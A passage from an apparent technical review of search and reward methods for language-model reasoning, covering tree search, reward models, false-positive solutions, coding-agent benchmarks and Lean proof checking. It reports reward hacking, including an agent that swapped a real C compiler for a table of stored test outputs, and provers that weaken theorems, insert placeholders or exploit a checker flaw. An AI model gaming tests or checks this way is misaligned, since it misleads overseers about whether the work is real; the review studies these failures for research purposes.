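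With more samples, the chosen answer switched from correct to wrong more often. The highest-scoring wrong answer was usually rare, reached by fewer than five samples. Li and colleagues think that reward models misjudge such answers because their training data seldom included anything similar. A baseline would strengthen the evidence, because on many questions most wrong answers may be rare anyway.

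Variety was the third difficulty. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's text more random, steadily lowered the accuracy of best-of-N, while majority voting and coverage held up until the temperature passed 0.9. MCTS worked best with five branches per node and trees only three to five levels deep. Together with the results of Yu and colleagues, this suggests that varied paths are more likely to include a correct one but also give the grader more unfamiliar wrong ones to misjudge.

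Li and colleagues designed a search called CRISP to address all three problems. In each round the model writes complete paths, and the program groups them by final answer and adds up the normalised scores in each group. If all paths agree, the program stops and returns their answer. Otherwise, the model continues in the next round from the beginnings of high-scoring paths in the leading groups. With the PRM as grader, accuracy on MATH was as follows.

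| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N | 61% | 62% |
| Best-of-N, scores added by answer | 60% | 62% |
| MCTS | 71% | 57% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
| CRISP | 76% | 67% |

Adding up the scores of solutions with the same answer made almost no difference to best-of-N, so grouping alone can't explain CRISP's lead. Li and colleagues report that removing any one part of the method lowered its accuracy. CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-N on MATH and less than half as many as beam search.

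### What step scorers respond to

If graders misjudge unfamiliar paths, it matters which features of a step they use. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) split each step into a thought in ordinary language and the calculation that carries it out. They ran MCTS on training problems, collected pairs of steps with clearly different success rates, and trained graders that saw different parts of the text. Each grader then guided Llama-3-8B-Instruct by choosing the candidate it rated highest out of five at every step.

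| What the scorer saw | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one attempt | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All thoughts and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations, no thoughts | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Only the latest calculation | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Everything so far and the next thought, before its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the thoughts barely reduced the gain, and keeping only the latest calculation preserved most of it on MATH. With a scorer built on a different model, removing the thoughts again had little effect, but keeping only the latest calculation preserved less than half of the gain on MATH. Ma and colleagues conclude that step scorers can judge whether calculations are consistent with one another but have difficulty judging reasoning in ordinary language.

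This is a serious weakness for detecting false positives. In the garden example, both calculations in path B are correct and would give the cost of fencing the garden at 3 euros per metre. The mistake is in the wording, which labels a perimeter as an area. The experiment counted only final answers, so it didn't measure how many such paths the scorers accepted.

### Searches that kept improving

Two later studies show that a decline can be avoided. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) changed the search rule but kept the same model and grader. They started with a search in the style of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines MCTS with a learned value model. With Llama2-7B on GSM8K and the Game of 24, the accuracy of this search fell at large budgets. The failed searches spent most of their trials on a few first steps and then favoured the step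 tried most often.

The replacement, ReSCALE, divides the trials among candidate steps by sequential halving. With 8 candidates and 24 trials, it tries each candidate once and drops the worse half. It then tries the remaining four twice each and drops the worse two, and finally tries the last two four times each and picks the better one. It also adds random noise to the initial ranking, so that candidates to which the language model assigns low probability sometimes get a trial.

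| Average accuracy | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero-style search | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the fall in the first row is much larger than the variation between settings, which was about one point. ReSCALE's gain from the medium to the large budget is within that variation, so the new rule removed the decline without clearly producing further gains. When Ugadiarov and colleagues removed sequential halving, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.7 points. An imperfect grader therefore only partly explains a decline, since a search rule that commits too early can turn small scoring errors into wrong choices. The experiment used one model, already old by 2026, and the result may not hold for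 graders with larger or more systematic errors.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used a simple search and put the computation into checking solutions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem, then judged each one up to 50 times, and the program averaged the verdicts. When several solutions nearly tied for the top score, the model compared them in pairs. The method solved 8 of 15 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 4 for a majority vote and 1 for a single attempt. It solved 97 of 140 problems in a reasoning set, compared with 75 and 63. These are single runs, and the AIME sample is tiny, but the method beat both alternatives on all four problem sets.

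Zhao and colleagues also found that checking became more accurate as the pool grew. They measured this on problems where at least one sample had the right answer but a majority vote failed. They had expected accuracy to fall, because with more samples the checker has more wrong solutions to reject. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and free of minor errors, which makes it easier to recognise. This corresponds to the case in the earlier rise-and-fall calculation where a few sound paths outscore every wrong one.

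In one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The checker gave that solution 0.98, and no wrong answer scored above 0.76. A majority vote returns 1, and so does any method that adds up the scores for each answer, because 124 scores total more than 0.98 even if they average only 0.01. The grouping that protects CRISP from rare wrong answers would therefore also have rejected this correct one, and whether to trust a rare answer depends on how good the checker is.

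Zhao and colleagues used a model to judge complete solutions, so their success is not evidence that the same model could guide a tree search by scoring unfinished ones. Their method also takes a lot of compute, because it makes up to 10,000 judgements per problem.

### External tree search in late 2026

In an external tree search, a separate program keeps track of the branches and decides which to extend. Since *DeepSeek-R1*, its main competitor has been a model trained to try out and revise ideas within one long path. Li and colleagues compared CRISP, applied to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The trained version scored higher on MATH (88 percent to 79), but CRISP scored higher on commonsense questions (72 to 65) and logic questions (59 to 50). The researchers also report that CRISP used about 1,000 tokens per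 MATH problem, compared with 9,600 for the trained version. The 1,000 figure is probably the length of one path, since their separate comparison of token use gives CRISP's total as about 11,500 per MATH problem.

In their August 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks with a reliable check on the final result, such as programs with tests or mathematics with numerical answers. They advise against it when scores are only weakly related to correctness, questions are easy, or checking uses up most of the budget. In those cases, ranking a few finished samples or taking a small majority vote is often better. They name computation and reward quality as the two main obstacles.

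Tree search is also still used to produce training data, as in the work of Guan and colleagues. In September 2026, He and colleagues included the reward model's error in their theory of beam search, and other groups have built searches that allow for the grader's uncertainty. Most of the tree-search experiments in this section used language models and graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None used a grader as capable as the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the decline would remain with a grader that capable.

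## Unsound reasoning that passes the final check, 2025 to 2026

Many of the declines described so far began with a grader that gave high scores to bad paths. An outcome reward takes almost no compute and avoids this risk because it has no trained scorer whose errors a search could exploit. But it can't reject false positives, which are paths that pass the final check despite unsound reasoning. From 2025 on, several groups measured how common these are.

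### Rewards taken from the search tree

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, combined tree search with this kind of reward. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on trees that the models grew during training. The program starts new branches at the tokens where the model was least certain and continues each branch to a final answer. The value V of a step is the share of the leaves below it that have the right answer, and the step's reward is

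R(s) = [V(s) − V(root)] + [V(s) − V(parent)]

A step gets a larger reward if it does better than both the whole tree and the step before it. Because early steps belong to many paths, the program divides each reward by the square root of the number of leaves below the step.

Hou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model using tree search. Its accuracy averaged 44.5 percent on six sets of mathematics and programming problems, compared with 41.6 percent after training on independent paths. They call their rewards "inherently resistant to reward hacking" because the rewards come from the current model's tree and need no separate reward model.

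That is true of hacking that exploits a trained grader, but the rewards don't protect against false positives. In the garden example, three of the four leaves are right, so V(root) is 0.75. The sound step A and the unsound step B each have a value of 1 and a reward of 0.5. The sound step C has a value of 0.5 and a reward of −0.5, or −0.35 after the division. Training on this tree would make the model more likely to use a perimeter as an area and less likely to divide a square into triangles.

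### What people found in the returned solutions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions that searches returned. They tested best-of-N and a weighted vote on problems from AIME, a high-school competition. They also tested two tree searches, MCTS and a beam search split into independent subtrees, on 100 MATH problems. For the vote, the annotators read the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

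The annotators looked for four types of error. Each example below comes from a solution with the right final answer.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Jump in reasoning | Seven steps describe what to calculate, but the solution calculates nothing and then gives the answer 245. |
| Logical error | To find a maximum, the solution assumes the values of a quadratic at three points and never shows that other values can't give more. |
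| Calculation error | The solution evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but needs only the whole-number part, 3. |
| Conceptual error | The solution reads a tower of twenty-four powers as a tower of four, but the last digit is 6 in both cases. |

Logical errors were the most common. The annotators could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer, so which errors counted was partly a matter of judgement. Another reader might have excused the calculation error in the table.

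As N grew, automatic accuracy (the share of answers that were right) and checked accuracy (the share that were right and had sound reasoning) generally rose together, but a gap between them remained. More search found more sound solutions but did not eliminate unsound ones. The false-positive rate, which is the share of right answers with unsound reasoning, can fall even if the gap stays the same. For example, if automatic accuracy rises from 20 to 40 percent and the gap stays at 5 percentage points, the rate falls from 25 to 12.5 percent.

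The false-positive rate was substantially higher among the right answers counted in coverage than among those chosen by best-of-N. Coverage counts a problem as solved even if the model gets it right only once in hundreds of attempts, and Brown and colleagues had found unsound reasoning mostly on rarely solved problems. Published coverage figures may therefore overstate how much a perfect grader could gain by choosing among the samples.

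The rate was also higher on harder problem sets, and it depended on the model's training. On AIME, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general-purpose model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

These false positives are difficult to detect automatically. GPT-4o did poorly at recognising them in a set of 453 human-labelled solutions. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for different solutions and found the false positives scattered among the sound solutions and the wrong answers.

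### Answers that appear without a derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with an outcome reward. On AIME 2024, its ordinary coverage kept rising with more samples, but coverage that counted only sound solutions levelled off at about 64. Annotators sorted the model's false positives into six types:

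| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
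| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Wang and colleagues' annotators could have excused some of the errors in the last row, so the two studies' false-positive rates aren't directly comparable.

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the problem set. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 percent of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of problems with other false positives.

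Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers during its original training and used them when a derivation failed. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. The model could also have used features of a problem to narrow the range of plausible answers.

They then picked 32 problems that their model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Two models from 2025 were tested on these problems, and 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems invite unsound solutions, so typical rates would be lower.

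### Shortcuts on harder questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* covers newer models and adds physics and chemistry. It counts a solution as a shortcut if, at the step the problem is meant to test, the model guesses, recalls or searches for a result instead of deriving it. A panel of language models flagged 2.2 percent of solutions on easy problems, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

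These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. Among right answers to the two harder groups, shortcuts made up 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest share, and 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. The other nine models were between 11 and 29 percent.

A shortcut can be sound. One problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers and found six primes that multiply to it. The study counts this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer. The percentages therefore include some sound solutions as well as false positives.

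The panel also made mistakes. Compared with labels from experts with doctorates, it missed 39 percent of the shortcuts and flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. The study describes its figures as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but 35 percent of the solutions in the expert-labeled sample were shortcuts. With the same error rates, the panel would overestimate any true share below about 30 percent. Its false alarm rate must be lower on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2 percent of solutions. The figure for any particular model could be too high or too low.

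Another experiment tested whether the models could have derived the answers they guessed, using several instructions to avoid shortcuts or abstain. Under the strictest instruction, three leading models answered 33.3 percent of hard questions correctly, down from 41.5 percent, and abstained on 22.5 percent. The share answered correctly without shortcuts fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, but it should have risen if the models could have derived the answers they guessed. On competition mathematics, that share rose from 51.9 to 56.2 percent under a milder instruction, so some of the guessing there was avoidable.

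### Whether training passes the flaw on

An outcome reward gives every step of a solution the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model and found that 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9 percent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Training on final answers would therefore reward many wrong steps and penalise many correct ones.

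Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such training nevertheless improves the reasoning. Let p be the share of a model's paths that are sound, α the chance that a sound path reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound path. The training method compares each path's reward with the average for a group of paths on the same problem. The difference, divided by the standard deviation σ, is the path's advantage. Paths with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In large groups, the average advantages are

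- sound paths: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound paths: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, sound paths have a positive advantage on average and unsound paths a negative one, so Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound paths rises steadily. The assumption that α is greater than β is plausible for most problems, since sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer and mistakes usually don't. They acknowledge that it can fail when a model has a wrong habit that happens to give the right answer.

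The average for unsound paths can also hide large differences between them. Suppose a model solves one problem in three ways:

| Kind of path | Share of paths | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| Unsound, but always right on this problem | 10% | 100% | +1.20 |
| Other unsound paths | 60% | 1 in 15 | −0.70 |

Here α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, so the assumption holds and the average advantage of all unsound paths is −0.43. Training at first increases the share of sound paths, but it favours the lucky method even more, because that method always gives the right answer. Once the other unsound paths become rare, nearly all unsound paths use the lucky method, so β is greater than α. From then on, training favours the lucky method over sound reasoning. The theorem's assumption can therefore hold at the start of training and fail later because of the training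 itself. Training on varied problems gives some protection, since a method that is lucky on one problem will usually fail on others.

Wen and colleagues tested their argument on a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Given enough samples, the original model matched or overtook the trained one in ordinary coverage. They then had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning several times and counted only solutions it accepted. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the original model's training cutoff. The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions.

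In their own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the beginning. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all of the easier training problems right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little more at that point, because all the advantages are zero when every path in a group gets the same reward.

Mang and colleagues compared training on final answers with rewarding the reasoning. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must establish. A small model learned to score solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and these scores replaced the outcome reward. The researchers tested both methods on AIME 2024 with 1,024 samples.

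| Coverage | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the test problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed.

Mang and colleagues also used Gemini to judge which solutions were sound, so training may have taught the model to meet Gemini's particular standards. Human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, and its higher ordinary coverage doesn't depend on Gemini's judgements. But some of the gain may come from learning from a much stronger model rather than from the rubrics, and the study did not separate the two effects. The method also brings back a trained scorer that a model could exploit. Even among solutions with the top score of 10, 17.6 percent were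 false positives.

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Wen and colleagues found that training on final answers improved the reasoning compared with no such training. Mang and colleagues found that also rewarding the reasoning removed many flaws that remained after training on final answers alone.

Wang and colleagues' evidence that training on final answers increases false positives is weaker. A model trained this way had a false-positive rate of 25.9 percent on AIME, compared with 16.0 percent for a differently trained model of the same size. With 90 problems, these rates correspond to 7 false positives among 27 right answers for the first model and 4 among 25 for the second, which leaves 20 and 21 sound solutions. A difference of three false positives could easily be due to chance.

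Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tested another way to reward reasoning. One model, the planner, writes the reasoning, and a second model, which stays fixed, uses it to produce the answer or program. The planner's reward is

½ × (1 if the result is correct, otherwise 0) + ½ × quality × uplift

Quality is a trained scorer's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1. Uplift is the second model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3 percent accuracy on programming tasks after training on correctness alone and 54.9 percent after training with the full reward. When Han and colleagues removed uplift and rewarded quality directly, accuracy was 51.6 percent, slightly below the result for correctness alone.

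The tests count correct results, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder. Uplift wouldn't reveal the mistake in path B either, because telling the second model that there are 16 square metres to pave would help it reach 48. Only the quality score could penalise the mistake.

On some tasks, a model's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning affected its answer and whether another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. On tasks where both measures were low after training, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. An outcome reward provides little incentive for sound steps if the answer doesn't depend on them.

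Training doesn't always amplify false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write programs, with rewards based on ordinary test suites, some of which accept wrong programs. The reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the models still improved. One possible reason is that the gaps in the tests differed from task to task, so the model had no general trick to learn. Guu and colleagues make a similar argument, that the effects of unrelated spurious programs tend to cancel out.

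### Coding agents that search for longer

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run tests and revise its work over many steps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their programs until those tests passed. They never saw a second set of tests, which used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

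Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in task size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

They also tracked how the gap changed during the search under three strategies. One was a tree search in which each node is a complete version of the program and the search extends the version with the best visible score. The other two revised a single sequence of versions, and one of these kept the best version so far. The typical gap did not close under any strategy. It grew late in the search under two of them, including tree search, and the worst gaps often grew too. No strategy was consistently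 best. Tree search gave one agent its highest hidden score and another its largest gap.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can widen without reward hacking. If a program that doesn't exploit the tests improves from 50 to 100 percent on the visible tests and from 45 to 80 percent on the hidden ones, the gap grows from 5 to 20 points even though the program is much better. Combinations of features are also harder to get right, so incomplete work can leave a gap even without an exploit. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately, and the features did not work together.

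In one clear case of over-optimisation, however, the search replaced a better program with a worse one. The task was to write a C compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same tree search, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. The search selected this version, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

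Adding combined tests to the visible set did not reliably solve the problem. It reduced the database's gap from 35 to 9 points but widened the compiler's by 25 points.

### Proof checkers as rewards

A formal proof comes much closer to closing this loophole. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, and Lean is a widely used language and program for it. A search can use the checker's result as its outcome reward, as *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) does. If the checker works correctly, every path that earns the reward is sound, so trying more paths doesn't increase the risk of a false positive.

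In the garden example, path B would fail because no rule allows a proof to replace an area with a perimeter. Path D would pass because its reasoning holds for sides of 4 and the theorem concerns only this garden. Someone who wants a method for every square has to state the theorem for every side length, which D does not prove.

Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Lean in this way on open problems. Their best agent resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

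The remaining weak point is the theorem statement. If someone states a theorem about natural numbers n and accidentally adds the condition n < 0, the proof is trivial because no such number exists. Lean would accept the proof, although it establishes nothing of interest. People therefore need to read the statement and its definitions, but this usually takes far less work than reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state: every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the AI-assisted proof of November 2026.

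An agent that can edit the whole file has other ways to earn the reward. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists three: weakening the theorem, leaving a placeholder where a proof should be, and adding an axiom that assumes what the agent needs. The system in that paper prevents all three by locking the statement, rejecting placeholders and allowing only approved axioms. A separate agent writes the statement first, so the agent searching for a proof can't choose an easier theorem.

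The checking software can also have faults. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* notes that one of DeepSeek's theorem-proving models exploited a flaw in an earlier version of Lean, and recommends rechecking accepted proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each inference. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. The mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) argues that such code is strong evidence only after tests have ruled out these tricks, and that in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

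## Choosing the path the model is most confident in, 2025 to 2026

A program can compute a measure of confidence from the language model's own probabilities or from agreement among its samples. This requires neither the formal theorem that a proof checker needs nor the known answer or set of tests that an outcome reward needs. Confidence also seems a natural way to catch false positives. If a path jumps to the right answer without deriving it, the model should have assigned that jump a low probability. An answer that many probable paths lead to should also turn up again when the model starts over, whereas one reached by luck should be hard to repeat.

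Both arguments assume that unsound steps are improbable. This is reasonable for random slips but not for habitual mistakes. A model that usually confuses area with perimeter gives path B in the garden example a high probability and writes it often. Memorised answers are another exception. On most of the problems where Mang and colleagues found miracle steps, the right answer was already among the model's 64 most probable answers, so the jump to it may not have been improbable.

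### Measures that rank paths differently

The simplest measure of confidence in a path is its probability P, the product of the probabilities of its tokens or steps. P favours short paths, which is why exact search in translation often returned an empty output. Length normalisation replaces P with the average log probability per step, (log P)/n for a path of n steps. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which is easier to interpret. The paths in this table are invented.

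| Path | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Two steps at 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Twenty steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

Ranking by the product puts the two-step path, which has the least working, above the path of twenty careful steps. Ranking by the average reverses this order but puts the last path second, because its nineteen routine steps offset an improbable jump that a confidence score should expose. Adding predictable filler can also raise the average, as it can in translation.

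Both measures depend on wording as well as reasoning. If the model could express a deduction in two equally likely ways, neither wording can have a probability above 0.5, even if the model always makes that deduction.

Entropy and self-certainty use the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model didn't write. The entropy at one position is −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the probability of token j. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so low average entropy along a path means high confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal:

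self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σ_i Σ_j log( V · p_ij )

Here n is the number of tokens in the output, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. Higher values mean greater confidence. Entropy and self-certainty can disagree, as an invented vocabulary of four tokens shows:

| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
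| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the model splits most of its probability about equally between two tokens, yet its self-certainty is nearly twice as high because it gives the other two almost no probability. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all the terms in the sum come from tokens the model would hardly ever write.

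Agreement is the share of samples that end in the same answer, regardless of their wording or reasoning. Paths A and B in the garden example both end in 48, so they have the same agreement score. When a search chooses training paths, agreement therefore filters out false positives no better than an outcome reward does.

All of these measures describe the model that writes the path. A PRM's uncertainty about its own scores is a separate quantity.

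### Choosing among finished paths

Best-of-N can use self-certainty in place of a trained grader. Zhao and colleagues report that Kang, Zhao and Song, also in 2025, found self-certainty good at identifying high-quality answers. Among the confidence measures compared, it was the only one that became more useful as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues add that it is reportedly less biased towards long outputs than entropy is.

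Results improved with more candidates, whereas with many trained graders they got worse. In their own tests on MATH, Zhao and colleagues found that right answers had significantly higher self-certainty than wrong ones. But a higher average isn't enough for best-of-N, because Yano and colleagues showed that the choice among very many candidates depends on whether right or wrong answers produce the most extreme scores.

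### Confidence inside a tree search

A tree search that answers factual questions can't check its rollouts unless it already has the answers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, therefore replaced rollouts with the model's own assessment. After each step, the model checks the key facts, gives the path a score r₀, and states its confidence c₀ in that score. When a path ends in an answer that the model then rejects, the program passes that path's score back up the tree. The value of a step is

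Q = c₀ · r₀ + (1 − c₀) · r̄

where r̄ is the average of the scores passed back. Suppose the model gives a step a score of 0.9, and the paths that continue from it fail with an average score of 0.2. If its stated confidence was 0.3, the value falls to 0.41. If its confidence was 0.9, the value is still 0.83, and no number of failures can bring it below 0.81. Ordinary MCTS would eventually bring it down to 0.2. The program also divides the bonus for rarely tried steps by c₀, so that it explores more where the model is unsure.

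MASTER scored 76 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and 80 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the confidence weights contributed. The same model proposes the steps, scores them, rates its confidence and accepts the final answer, so the information its tools return is almost the only thing that can correct a mistake made with high confidence.

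Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, used entropy to reward progress. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. In one test, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the model has to decide whether to keep its answer. Their method, SMART, collects training paths with MCTS and then trains the model on them by reinforcement learning. Each step earns

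progress reward = entropy of the answer before the step − entropy after it

and the finished path earns a further 1 if its answer is right. The search also adapts its width to the model's uncertainty. It starts a new branch with each of the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.9, so an unsure model gets more branches. The table gives the share of truthful answers for three models with 7 billion parameters.

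| | LLaMA2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection from the user | 55.6% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| Objection, original model | 12.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| Objection, MCTS with outcome reward only | 36.9% | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| Objection, SMART | 51.6% | 50.2% | 59.6% |

SMART recovers most or all of the accuracy lost to the objection. Some of its lead over the outcome-only search may come from the adaptive width rather than the progress reward.

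A model can raise the progress reward by becoming more certain of a wrong answer. Beigi and colleagues describe the reward as a gain in certainty about the correct answer, but they calculate it from the entropy, or spread, of the model's own answers, which does not depend on which answer is right. If the model gives equal probability to its own correct answer and the user's false one after the objection, the entropy is 0.69. A step that raises the probability of either answer to 95 percent lowers the entropy to 0.20, so the model receives the same reward of 0.49 whether it keeps the correct answer or adopts the false one.

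Only the outcome reward separates the two, by adding 1 to the path that stands firm, and that may not always be enough. If the model starts with eight equally likely answers, becoming certain of a wrong one earns log 8, or 2.08, whereas reaching the right answer while remaining just as unsure earns only 1. Beigi and colleagues rescale the progress rewards, which may prevent this. Their search also scores each rollout by adding the outcome reward to the sum of the progress rewards. The outcome reward requires the right answer, which Beigi and colleagues had for their training questions. Without that answer, the search would be guided only by the progress reward, which does not favor right answers over wrong ones.

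One of their tests suggests that SMART did more than train the model to resist corrections. When the LLaMA2 model had answered wrongly and the user tentatively offered the right answer, it accepted the correction 72.1 percent of the time with SMART, compared with 47.8 percent after reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Beigi and colleagues also report that methods with a larger drop in entropy per step did better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But they calculated that drop only for successful paths, which excludes those where the model became confident in a wrong answer.

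Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, used confidence to choose which wrong path to train the model against. They ran MCTS while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. When a round of search found no right answer, the program picked the path with the lowest average entropy. They compared this rule with two others on six problem sets.

| Wrong path used in training | Average accuracy |
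|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.70% |
| Least confident | 61.90% |
| Random | 62.09% |
| Most confident | 62.95% |

The differences are small, but they fit Wu and colleagues' explanation that confident mistakes expose systematic errors, while unsure ones are mostly noise. The rule works because the program has already checked these paths against the correct answers and found them wrong. Without the answers, a search that preferred low entropy would rank the same paths highest. Wu and colleagues also tried a bonus for extending branches where the model was uncertain. The bonus made the paths more varied but lowered their average reward, and the standard version of the search does not use it.

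### Training a model to be more confident

When the model is fixed, a search can exploit a confidence score only by choosing among the paths the model generates. Training can change those paths, and sometimes the probabilities used to compute the score. Zhao and colleagues tested training with confidence as the only reward. Their successful method, Intuitor, samples several solutions to a problem, measures the self-certainty of each, and makes those with above-average scores more likely, without using reference answers. They also tried several alternatives, most of which failed.

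| What training rewarded | Result |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the output | Outputs quickly became shorter and accuracy fell sharply |
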